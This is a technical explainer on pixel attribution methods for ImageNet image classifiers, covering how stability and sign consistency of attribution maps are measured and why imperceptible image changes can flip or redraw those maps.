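# Stability and sign consistency of pixel attributions for ImageNet classifiers

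## Pixel attributions for image classifiers

A pixel attribution is a number that scores how much one pixel of an image counted for or against a classifier's decision. The attributions for all the pixels in an image form an attribution map, which software usually draws as a heatmap over the photograph. People use these maps to check whether a network that labels a picture "fireboat" relied on the boat or on something else in the frame. The attributions may change, and sometimes switch sign, when someone alters the image imperceptibly, recomputes the map, or retrains the network. How much they change depends a good deal on the explainer, the method that computes the map.

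### What the classifier computes

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The version from its recognition challenge has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. A typical classifier for it takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. The output is 1,000 raw scores, one per class, known as logits. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

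$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

Whether an explainer works on the logit or the probability can change the sign of an attribution. Suppose a patch of fur raises the logit for "tabby" by 1 and the logit for "tiger cat" by 2. The patch counts in favour of tabby if we use the logit. But if the two classes shared all the probability equally beforehand, tabby's probability drops from 50% to about 27%. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits for a related reason. When they generated images to represent a class, maximising the probability could succeed merely by lowering the scores of other classes. Some later work uses logits and some uses probabilities. *Local Additive Feature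 Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that puts most of these methods into one notation, uses the logit, as do the formulas below except where noted.

### A classifier with two pixels

For example, a classifier might score an image of two grey pixels as $2a - 3b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the pixels' brightness values, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With $a = b = 0.5$, the score is −0.5. Attributing that score to the pixels requires a reference image for comparison, called the baseline. Here the baseline is all black, so its score is 0.

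Going from black to 0.5, the first pixel moves the score by 2 × 0.5 = +1.0. The second moves it by −3 × 0.5 = −1.5. Those are the attributions. They are signed: the plus marks evidence for the class and the minus marks evidence against it. They add up to −0.5, which is exactly the change in score from the baseline to the image. This property is called completeness, and in general it reads

$$\sum_i \phi_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

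where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of input number $i$, $x$ is the image and $x'$ the baseline. In the example the black image scores 0, so the attributions happen to sum to the score itself. If black scored 4 and the image scored 10, they would have to sum to 6.

The weights 2 and −3 are also a kind of attribution. They give the effect of a small change in each pixel, whatever its brightness. If the image had $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the second pixel would still have the larger weight in magnitude, but it would contribute only −0.3, compared with +1.8 from the first. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the weights a local attribution and the contributions a global one, and argue that people who want an explanation usually want the contributions. They also prove that the five contribution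 methods they compare all give the same answer on a linear classifier like this one, but the methods give different answers on deep networks, which aren't linear.

Completeness doesn't determine which of them is right, because it fixes only the sum of the attributions, not how that sum is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey give an example in which two different answers both satisfy completeness. The score is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1.

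### Explainers that score every pixel

The oldest of the explainers here is the plain gradient:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Near a given image, even a complicated classifier is roughly linear, and the gradient gives the weights of that linear approximation. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network. To draw a map, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient and keep the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel.

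Gradient attribution's main weakness is saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input function that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

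$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input gives +1.0 and −1.5 on the two-pixel classifier. Completeness is guaranteed for any linear classifier but not for nonlinear ones, because the method still relies on one derivative at one point. The multiplication also makes the map depend directly on the pixel values. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a pixel stored as 0 always gets an attribution of 0, so a map for a black ball on a white background would leave out the ball. They add that an edge in the map may simply be an edge in the photograph.

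Integrated Gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the single derivative with an average over all the images on a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The image is the baseline, often black, at $\alpha = 0$, the photograph at $\alpha = 1$, and a faded version of the photograph in between. Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ grows, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all pixels, of the gradient times $(x_i - x'_i)$. Integrating that rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. Integrating along this line also deals with saturation, because the line passes through the stretch where the score was still rising.

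In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps bring the sum within 5% of the integral, and they recommend checking that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. According to *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024), Captum, a widely used explanation library for PyTorch, defaults to 50 steps and an all-zero baseline. For a network trained on zero-centred images, as Simonyan and colleagues' was, an all-zero input is the average training image, which for ImageNet is roughly plain grey rather than black. Two people can therefore both report "Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline" and have used different reference images.

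SmoothGrad keeps the gradient and averages it over noisy copies of the image:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + \epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got their best-looking ImageNet maps with noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. With enough copies, the average gradient is the gradient of a smoothed classifier, whose score is itself an average over noisy images. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs. Sarpong and Commey write the method with an absolute value inside the average, which the original formula lacks, and they note that this version is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. A pixel whose gradient flips evenly between +1 and −1 scores 0 in the original and 1 in the variant.

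GradientSHAP comes from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) proposed SHAP values as a common measure that several existing methods approximate, building on the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. For an image, the rule would be to add the pixels one at a time, record how much the score changes when each arrives, and average over every possible order. The number of pixel subsets to evaluate doubles with each extra pixel, so for a photograph nobody can do this exactly. GradientSHAP approximates it by drawing baselines at random, usually from real images, together with random points on the way from baseline to image:

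$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Erion, Janizek and colleagues call this quantity expected gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). It is Integrated Gradients averaged over many baselines, so its attributions sum to the input's score minus the average score of the baselines. Captum's version also adds noise to the input and assumes that input features are independent, although neighbouring pixels are not. By default it averages five random samples. That average can differ noticeably from the true expectation, so completeness holds only approximately in any one run.

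### Explainers that score regions

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of a network, where the image has become a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual feature. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute how strongly each grid $A^k$ affects the logit, by averaging the gradient over the grid's $Z$ cells. They then add the grids together with those weights:

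$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

For VGG, an older ImageNet network, the Grad-CAM map is 14 by 14. In a 224 by 224 photograph, each cell corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel block. The smooth gradations in published Grad-CAM pictures come from interpolation. The max in the formula sets every negative value to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only the places that support the class, and thought the negative ones probably belonged to other categories in the image. They also found that the maps located objects less well without the cut-off.

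LIME needs no gradients at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. They grey out random selections of patches and record the classifier's probability for the class each time (the probability, in this case, and not the logit). Then they fit a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where $z'$ lists which patches were left visible, by minimising

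$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered image, $f(z)$ is its probability, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for altered images that stay close to the original. Before the final fit, a selection step limits the explanation to a few patches (ten in the ImageNet example). The fit then gives each chosen patch one signed weight.

Because LIME's selections are random, a second run can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this randomness because distant samples count for less. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this view and identifies several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

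| Explainer | What gets a value | Random sampling | Sign in the original method | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Pixel | No | Dropped, by absolute value | No |
| Gradient times input | Pixel | No | Kept | Guaranteed for linear classifiers |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | No | Kept | Yes, up to step error |
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | Yes | Kept in the formula, often dropped in pictures | No |
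| GradientSHAP | Pixel | Yes | Kept | On average, against the mean baseline score |
| Grad-CAM | Grid cell | No | Negatives set to zero | No |
| LIME | Superpixel | Yes | Kept | Not guaranteed |

### Signed and absolute maps

Most of these methods produce signed numbers, and whoever draws the map chooses whether to keep the signs. In the two-pixel example, taking absolute values turns +1.0 and −1.5 into 1.0 and 1.5. The second pixel then looks more important than the first, and the map doesn't show that it counted against the class. Setting negative values to zero instead gives 1.0 and 0, and the second pixel disappears from the map.

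Smilkov and colleagues treat the choice between signed and absolute gradients as a question of visualisation that depends on the dataset. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digit is always white, so a positive gradient indicates support for the class. On ImageNet, they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this is because a white ball on a dark background would have a positive gradient and a dark ball on a bright background a negative one, although both images show a ball. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-gradient maps out of their comparison because such maps hide the difference between positive and negative evidence. The case for absolute values rests on how the maps look to a person, which is a fair basis for choosing a display but is not evidence that the signs carry no information. The sign of an attribution depends on the baseline, among other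 things.

Smaller decisions about drawing the heatmap affect the sign too. The attributions for a pixel's colour channels have to be combined into one number. If the red channel has an attribution of +0.3 and the blue channel −0.3, adding them gives 0, while taking the largest absolute value gives 0.3. Adding preserves completeness. The colours of the heatmap also vary. Ancona and colleagues describe the usual scheme as red for positive and blue for negative, but Sundararajan and colleagues used green for positive and red for negative in a map of a retinal scan.

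### What a user may want from a map

Stability means that the map changes little when the image changes slightly and the predicted class stays the same. Researchers score it by comparing the maps before and after the change. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) starts from the finding that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically alter its Integrated Gradients map while the prediction holds. Run consistency means that maps of the same image agree when the explainer runs again or when somebody retrains the classifier. Faithfulness means that the map reflects what the classifier computes. Researchers usually test it by removing or restoring the pixels the map ranks highest and measuring how the classifier's score changes. The plain gradient involves no random draws, so on a fixed network it returns essentially the same map every time, even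 for an input where saturation makes that map wrong.

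## How the stability of an attribution is measured

A stability score depends on which altered images the researcher tries and on how they compare the maps from before and after. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), which classifies properties of explanations, separates general alterations from adversarial ones, which are designed to change the explanation in a specific way while the image looks the same. According to a catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the measures differ mainly in how they define a similar input, but for attribution maps the method of comparison matters at least as much.

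In the formulas below, $\phi(x)$ is the attribution map of image $x$, written as one list, and $\tilde{x}$ is an altered copy of the image. The length $\|v\|$ of a list $v$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### The largest change near an image

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They proposed to check this with a local Lipschitz estimate:

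$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|}$$

The stability of an attribution map is estimated by the largest change in the map per unit of change in the image, within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original image. A lower value means the map is more stable.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for that largest value with Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new image to try based on the results so far. They allowed 200 tries per image, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. On ImageNet photographs the search took too much computation to repeat across a dataset, so they ran it on only a few. In their example, a ResNet, a common type of ImageNet classifier, gave the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for the original photograph and 0.7307 for the altered one. The two photographs look almost identical, but their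 gradient maps are very different.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division and called the result max-sensitivity:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le r} \|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|$$

The reason for using max-sensitivity instead of the Lipschitz ratio is that the ratio can be infinite. Many image networks use the ReLU activation function, which makes the classifier piecewise linear. The gradient is constant within each piece and can jump at the border between two pieces. Two images on either side of a border can be arbitrarily close, so dividing the jump by their distance can give an arbitrarily large number. Max-sensitivity stays finite because it doesn't divide by the distance. Where the Lipschitz ratio is bounded, max-sensitivity is at most $r$ times that bound.

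Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum from 50 randomly changed copies of the image, in which no input value moves by more than 0.1. The estimate cannot exceed the true maximum but may fall below it, because 50 random changes to 150,528 input values cover very few of the possible directions and may miss the worst case. The score therefore measures sensitivity to random noise much better than sensitivity to a deliberate attack.

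### Maps of different scale

On the two-pixel classifier from earlier, which scores an image as $2a - 3b$, gradient times input gives the attributions $2a$ and $-3b$. At $a = b = 0.5$, brightening the second pixel by 0.1 changes its attribution by −0.3, and no other alteration of length 0.1 moves the map further. Suppose someone then rewrites the explainer so that it returns half of every attribution:

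| Measure (radius 0.1) | Original map | Every attribution halved |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 3 | 1.5 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Relative input stability (defined below) | 1 | 1 |

Halving every attribution changes nothing that a user would care about. Each pixel keeps its sign and rank, and the heatmap looks the same if the software scales its colours to the largest attribution. But the halved explainer looks twice as stable on the Lipschitz estimate and on max-sensitivity, so neither measure can compare explainers whose maps differ in scale.

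Maps can easily differ in scale. With two classes and a prediction at 99% confidence, the gradient of the probability is about a hundredth of the gradient of the difference between the logits, so the same explainer would look far more stable if it were applied to the probability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of their estimate is ideal and use it to compare explainers with each other, but differences in scale undermine such comparisons. Some of the gap they found between methods like LIME and the gradient methods could be due to scale.

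The usual fix is to normalise the maps. Yeh and colleagues rescaled every map to length 1 before they computed max-sensitivity, so scores run from 0 to 2. Two maps with nothing in common are about 1.41 apart; for comparison, gradient times input scored 1.16 on ImageNet. Captum divides the change by the length of the original map, but doesn't rescale the altered image's map. If an alteration doubles every attribution, Yeh and colleagues' version gives 0 and Captum's gives 1. The toolkit attribench also normalises the maps, while Quantus, another toolkit for evaluating explanations, offers normalisation as an option that is off by default. The libraries also differ in how they alter the image. Captum draws 10 copies with changes of up to 0.02 by default, and Quantus draws 200 with Gaussian noise. A max-sensitivity score means little unless the paper also reports these settings.

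### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, got rid of the scale problem by using percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{\tilde{x} - x}{x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The divisions inside the bars are entry by entry, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a tiny constant that keeps the denominator above zero. The maximum covers only altered images near $x$ that have the same predicted class as $x$. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable map.

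Relative representation stability and relative output stability keep the numerator and replace the denominator. With $h(x)$ for the values inside the network at some layer and $S(x)$ for the list of logits, the denominators are

$$\text{RRS: } \max\left(\left\|\frac{h(\tilde{x}) - h(x)}{h(x)}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right) \qquad \text{ROS: } \max\big(\|S(\tilde{x}) - S(x)\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)$$

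Agarwal and colleagues motivate these measures with a small network trained on two-dimensional points. When they moved some points slightly, the network's predictions stayed the same, but for some of those points its internal values became close to those of points in the other class. They argue that an explanation should change when the network reaches the same prediction in a different way. Relative input stability would penalize the explainer for this change because the input barely moved. Relative representation stability divides the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal values, which is large here.

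When change is measured in percentages, attributions near zero can dominate the score. A change from 0.0001 to 0.0003 is 200%, the same as a change from 1 to 3, and an ImageNet map can hold many attributions near zero. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, and a percentage change from zero is undefined. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on tables of data about credit, bail and income, not on images. Their neural network had a single hidden layer, so they had little choice about which internal values to use, but the score for a deep ImageNet network could depend on the layer. Relative output stability also depends on the scale of the classifier's logits. Its denominator is a plain difference in logits, so doubling every logit halves the score.

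An explainer that gives every pixel of every image the same nonzero value scores 0, the best possible score, on the Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and the relative measures. Yeh and colleagues note this about max-sensitivity. A fixed blob in the middle of the frame would score equally well under noise. Because photographers tend to centre their subjects, it might also look like a reasonable explanation.

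### Structure, ranks and top pixels

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (FASS; Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) is a benchmark that compares attribution maps using three measures that ignore overall scale. It reports the three separately and also averages them into one score.

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ window by window:

$$\text{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + c_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + c_2)}{(\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + c_1)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + c_2)}$$

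Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance within a window of 11 by 11 pixels, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two maps rise and fall in the same places. Identical maps score 1. FASS first rescales each map so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1, and sets $c_1 = 0.0001$ and $c_2 = 0.0009$ to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

The rescaling can inflate the score. If one pixel has an extreme attribution, rescaling squeezes all the others into a narrow range. Suppose both maps have the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.01 in some window, and their patterns are unrelated, so the covariance is 0. The score is then 0.0009 / 0.0011, or about 0.82, almost entirely because of the constant $c_2$.

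Spearman rank correlation replaces each attribution with its rank in the map and correlates the ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j (r_j - \bar{r})(s_j - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (r_j - \bar{r})^2 \sum_j (s_j - \bar{s})^2}}$$

where $r_j$ and $s_j$ are the ranks of entry $j$ in the two maps. The result is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. FASS reports $(\rho + 1)/2$ instead, so a score of 0.5 means no relation at all, and its ImageNet figure of 0.60 for Integrated Gradients corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2. Spearman's weakness is that every entry has equal weight. If most of a map is close to zero, the score mostly reflects the order of pixels that hardly matter.

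Top-$k$ overlap looks only at the highest attributions. If $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of the $k$ largest entries in each map, then

$$J_k(A, B) = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}$$

FASS uses $k = 100$, about 0.07% of the 150,528 entries. Two maps that share 50 of their top 100 entries score 50/150, or one third. Only exact matches in position count, so if the top entries form a thin vertical line that moves one pixel sideways, the overlap drops to 0, though a person would see the same map. The measure also takes the largest values of a signed map, so it ignores the strongest evidence against the class.

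### What the measures miss about the sign

If a map changes from (+1.0, −1.5) to (−1.0, +1.5), every pixel's attribution changes sign. Taking absolute values before comparing the two maps makes them identical, so every measure above gives a perfect score.

Taking absolute values can also make maps from different classifiers look alike. Yeh and colleagues gave the final layer of a ResNet-50 random weights, which destroyed the link between features and classes, and correlated the maps from before and after the change. For the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and their SmoothGrad versions, the rank correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 with signs kept and between 0.57 and 0.62 on absolute values. A good stability score on absolute maps may therefore depend heavily on the photograph or the earlier layers.

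Measures that keep the signs of the attributions can still miss sign changes. For example, if a map of three pixels changes from (−2, −1, 1) to (1, 2, 4), two of the pixels turn from evidence against the class into evidence for it. But the ranks stay the same, and the two maps are identical after FASS rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so SSIM, Spearman and top-$k$ overlap all indicate perfect agreement. Max-sensitivity on the raw maps would detect the change, but wouldn't show that it involved signs. Counting sign changes requires a separate measure, sign consistency.

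### Altered images that keep the predicted class

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar count an altered image only if the classifier still gives it the original top class. For a set of images $D$ and an alteration $\tau$, the images that count are

$$D_\tau = \{x \in D : \arg\max_c S_c(\tau(x)) = \arg\max_c S_c(x)\}$$

and retention is $|D_\tau| / |D|$. The argument is that an attribution explains a particular prediction. If noise turns "tabby" into "tiger cat", the old map explains one answer and the new map explains another, and a good explainer should return different maps. Counting that difference as instability would blame the explainer for something the classifier did.

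This argument is good when the explainer always explains the class that scores highest. It is weaker if the researcher asks about "tabby" both times, because both maps then explain the same logit.

The max-sensitivity formula does not require the prediction to stay the same. According to Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions*, all of the toolkit's robustness measures have an option to discard cases where the prediction changes. The option is off by default for max-sensitivity and on by default for relative input stability. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar write that Quantus assumes an unchanged prediction without enforcing it, but this is true only of some default settings.

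Checking that the top class is unchanged is a crude test of whether the classifier's decision has stayed the same. With 1,000 classes, the probability of "tabby" could fall from 95% to 30% and still be the highest. The classifier would have lost most of its evidence, so a large change in the map might be correct. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge this problem. They chose the rule because it needs no threshold and works for any architecture, and they leave the effect of a confidence limit as an open question. The bull mastiff example is more convincing than most because the probability changed by only 0.0001. Relative output stability also helps, because it divides by the change in the logits. Even an unchanged probability wouldn't be conclusive, as Agarwal and colleagues' small network illustrates.

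The condition also changes which images a score describes. For a given classifier and alteration, every explainer is scored on the same retained images, so comparing explainers is fair. Two classifiers, however, will usually retain different images. If one keeps its prediction on 90% of the altered images and the other on 20%, the second score describes only that 20%, which may be the easy images. A stability score should therefore be reported with the percentage of images retained.

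When a classifier is unstable, how much its explanations should change with it depends partly on what they are for. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that relies on the object and, in some images, on background noise. Someone debugging the classifier would want the map to include the noise, but someone using the classifier to learn about the world would want only the parts it relies on consistently. The two researchers suggest that the explanation may need to be more stable than the classifier for this second purpose.

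### Moving the map back

If a photograph is mirrored, a bird on the left side moves to the right, and a good attribution map should move with it. Comparing the two maps pixel by pixel would then match the bird in one with empty sky in the other, so the map of the altered image has to be transformed back before the comparison.

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, build this step into their consistency measure:

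$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,g)} \text{SSIM}\big(\phi(x),\ g^{-1}(\phi(g(x)))\big)$$

The sum runs over the $N$ pairs of an image $x$ and a transformation $g$ for which the prediction stays the same. For a flip, rotation or shift, $g^{-1}$ undoes the movement. A change in brightness, contrast or blur moves nothing, so the maps are compared as they are.

FASS includes a 15-degree rotation and a 20-pixel sideways shift. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar note that such changes break the alignment between the maps, but their formulas compare the maps directly, and they describe no step that moves one back. Without that step, an explainer whose map moved exactly with the object could still have no top-100 overlap. The penalty is probably larger for fine-grained maps like those of Integrated Gradients than for Grad-CAM, whose broad patches still overlap after a 20-pixel shift. Even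 with realignment, an ideal explainer would score slightly below 1, because rotating a map back blurs it a little and some of the picture leaves the frame.

Daroya and colleagues pair consistency with a measure they call sensitivity. For Yeh and colleagues high sensitivity is a fault, but here it is a virtue, because it covers the $M$ cases in which the prediction did change:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{M}\sum \big(1 - \text{SSIM}(\text{map before},\ \text{map after})\big)$$

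Some of these changes come from altering the image, with realignment where needed. Others come from the classifier, which Daroya and colleagues saved at several points during training so that they could compare its early maps with its final ones. The COSE score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, as a percentage:

$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}} \times 100\%$$

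COSE is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, so it is low if either one is low. With a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.1, COSE is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. The constant map that gets a perfect score on the earlier measures has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0.

Daroya and colleagues tested COSE on five other image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and a collection of bird species, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. The sensitivity half of the metric may not suit the bird photographs. A classifier might distinguish two similar species by the colour of the same patch of chest. If an alteration changes the prediction from one species to the other, a map of the pixels the classifier relied on could correctly stay the same, and COSE would give it a lower score.

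## Why an imperceptible change can redraw an attribution map

Consider a classifier whose score for an image of two grey pixels is $|a - b|$, the difference in brightness between them. A network can compute this with two ReLU units, each of which passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise:

$$f(a, b) = |a - b| = \text{ReLU}(a - b) + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$$

When the first pixel is brighter, only the left-hand unit is active and the score is $a - b$. When the second pixel is brighter, only the right-hand unit is active and the score is $b - a$. Two nearly identical images can therefore have opposite maps:

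| | Image (0.501, 0.500) | Image (0.499, 0.500) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gradient | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Gradient times input | +0.501, −0.500 | −0.499, +0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | +0.501, −0.500 | −0.499, +0.500 |

The images differ by 0.002 in one pixel, about half a brightness step in an 8-bit image. The output is the same, but every sign in the attribution map flips. The signs also flip with Integrated Gradients, because every image on the line from black to the photograph is a dimmer copy of the photograph. The same pixel is therefore the brighter one throughout, and the average gradient equals the final one. Both Integrated Gradients maps satisfy completeness.

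Both maps are correct, because the classifier measures contrast, and brightening a pixel raises the contrast only if that pixel is already the brighter one. But someone who saw only the first map might wrongly conclude that brightness in the first pixel is generally evidence for the class.

### Many units and many inputs

The first layer of VGG-16 alone has 3.2 million ReLU units, 64 at each of 224 by 224 positions. Each unit switches on or off at some boundary in the space of possible images. Crossing one boundary usually changes the gradient only a little, because one unit is a tiny part of a network this size. Redrawing the map generally takes many crossings, but an imperceptible change can cause them by altering all 150,528 input values at once.

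Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, estimate how far the gradient moves with the Hessian $H$, the table of the score's second derivatives. If the image changes by $\delta$, the gradient changes by roughly $H\delta$. For a linear classifier $H$ is zero, so the gradient is the same for every image. The simplest classifier whose gradient can change takes a weighted sum of the inputs and bends it with one nonlinear function, $S = g(w \cdot x)$. Every attribution then changes by the same fraction:

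$$\frac{\Delta\phi_i}{\phi_i} \approx (w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Suppose the 150,528 weights are all equal in size and $w$ has length 1. If each input moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the changes mostly cancel and $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$. If each input instead moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the changes add up and $w \cdot \delta$ is $388\epsilon$. For CIFAR-10, whose much smaller images have 3,072 inputs each, the same calculation gives $55\epsilon$. Ghorbani and colleagues found CIFAR-10 maps harder to disturb than ImageNet maps, as expected from this argument, although they used a different network for each dataset.

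This simple classifier doesn't explain a redrawn map, because every attribution changes by the same fraction and the heatmap looks the same after rescaling. The alteration that changes the gradient most also changes the score most, so it would be hard to disturb the map without affecting the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues show with a two-layer network that these two directions can differ, and they report from 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the directions can be orthogonal. An ImageNet classifier has many directions that leave the prediction nearly unchanged. For a very small change, keeping one logit fixed rules out one direction out of 150,528, and keeping all 1,000 logits fixed rules out at most 1,000.

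### Curvature of the output surface

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues describe the problem geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). All the images that get the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the gradient points in very different directions at two neighbouring images on the surface, the surface must bend sharply between them.

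For example, a classifier that outputs the value of the brighter of two pixels computes $\max(a, b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$. The images (0.501, 0.500) and (0.500, 0.501) both score 0.501, but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first and (0, 1) at the second. The images that score 0.501 form two edges of a square, and these two images lie on either side of the corner.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how much the gradient's direction can change. Their theorem covers networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

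$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer softplus comes to ReLU. With $n$ for the gradient rescaled to length 1, the limit for two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface is

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the images along which the output stays constant. On a folded surface that path can be much longer than the straight line, so $d$ can be large even when the two images look the same.

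The bound is proportional to $\beta$, so replacing ReLU with softplus reduces the effect. On the $\max$ classifier, softplus with $\beta = 1000$ gives gradients of (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73) at the two images. With $\beta = 1$, both gradients are within 0.0003 of (0.5, 0.5), because softplus rounds off the corner. But this version outputs about 1.19 instead of 0.501, so the smoother map is the gradient of a noticeably different function. Dombrowski and colleagues use softplus only to compute the map and keep the original network for predictions.

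Smoothing doesn't necessarily preserve the signs, either. In the $|a - b|$ example with $\beta = 1$, the gradient goes from (+0.0005, −0.0005) to (−0.0005, +0.0005). The change is tiny in absolute terms, but software that scales its colours to the largest attribution would still draw two opposite maps. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length and the two images to lie on a connected piece of the surface. It also gives only an upper limit, so although a low value guarantees a stable direction, a high value doesn't prove that the map will change. For ReLU itself, the curvature at a corner is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing.

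### Gradients that resemble noise

Depth may make the gradient more erratic. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built ReLU networks with random weights, a single number as input and 200 units per hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. With one hidden layer, the gradients resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are similar. With 24 layers, they resembled white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

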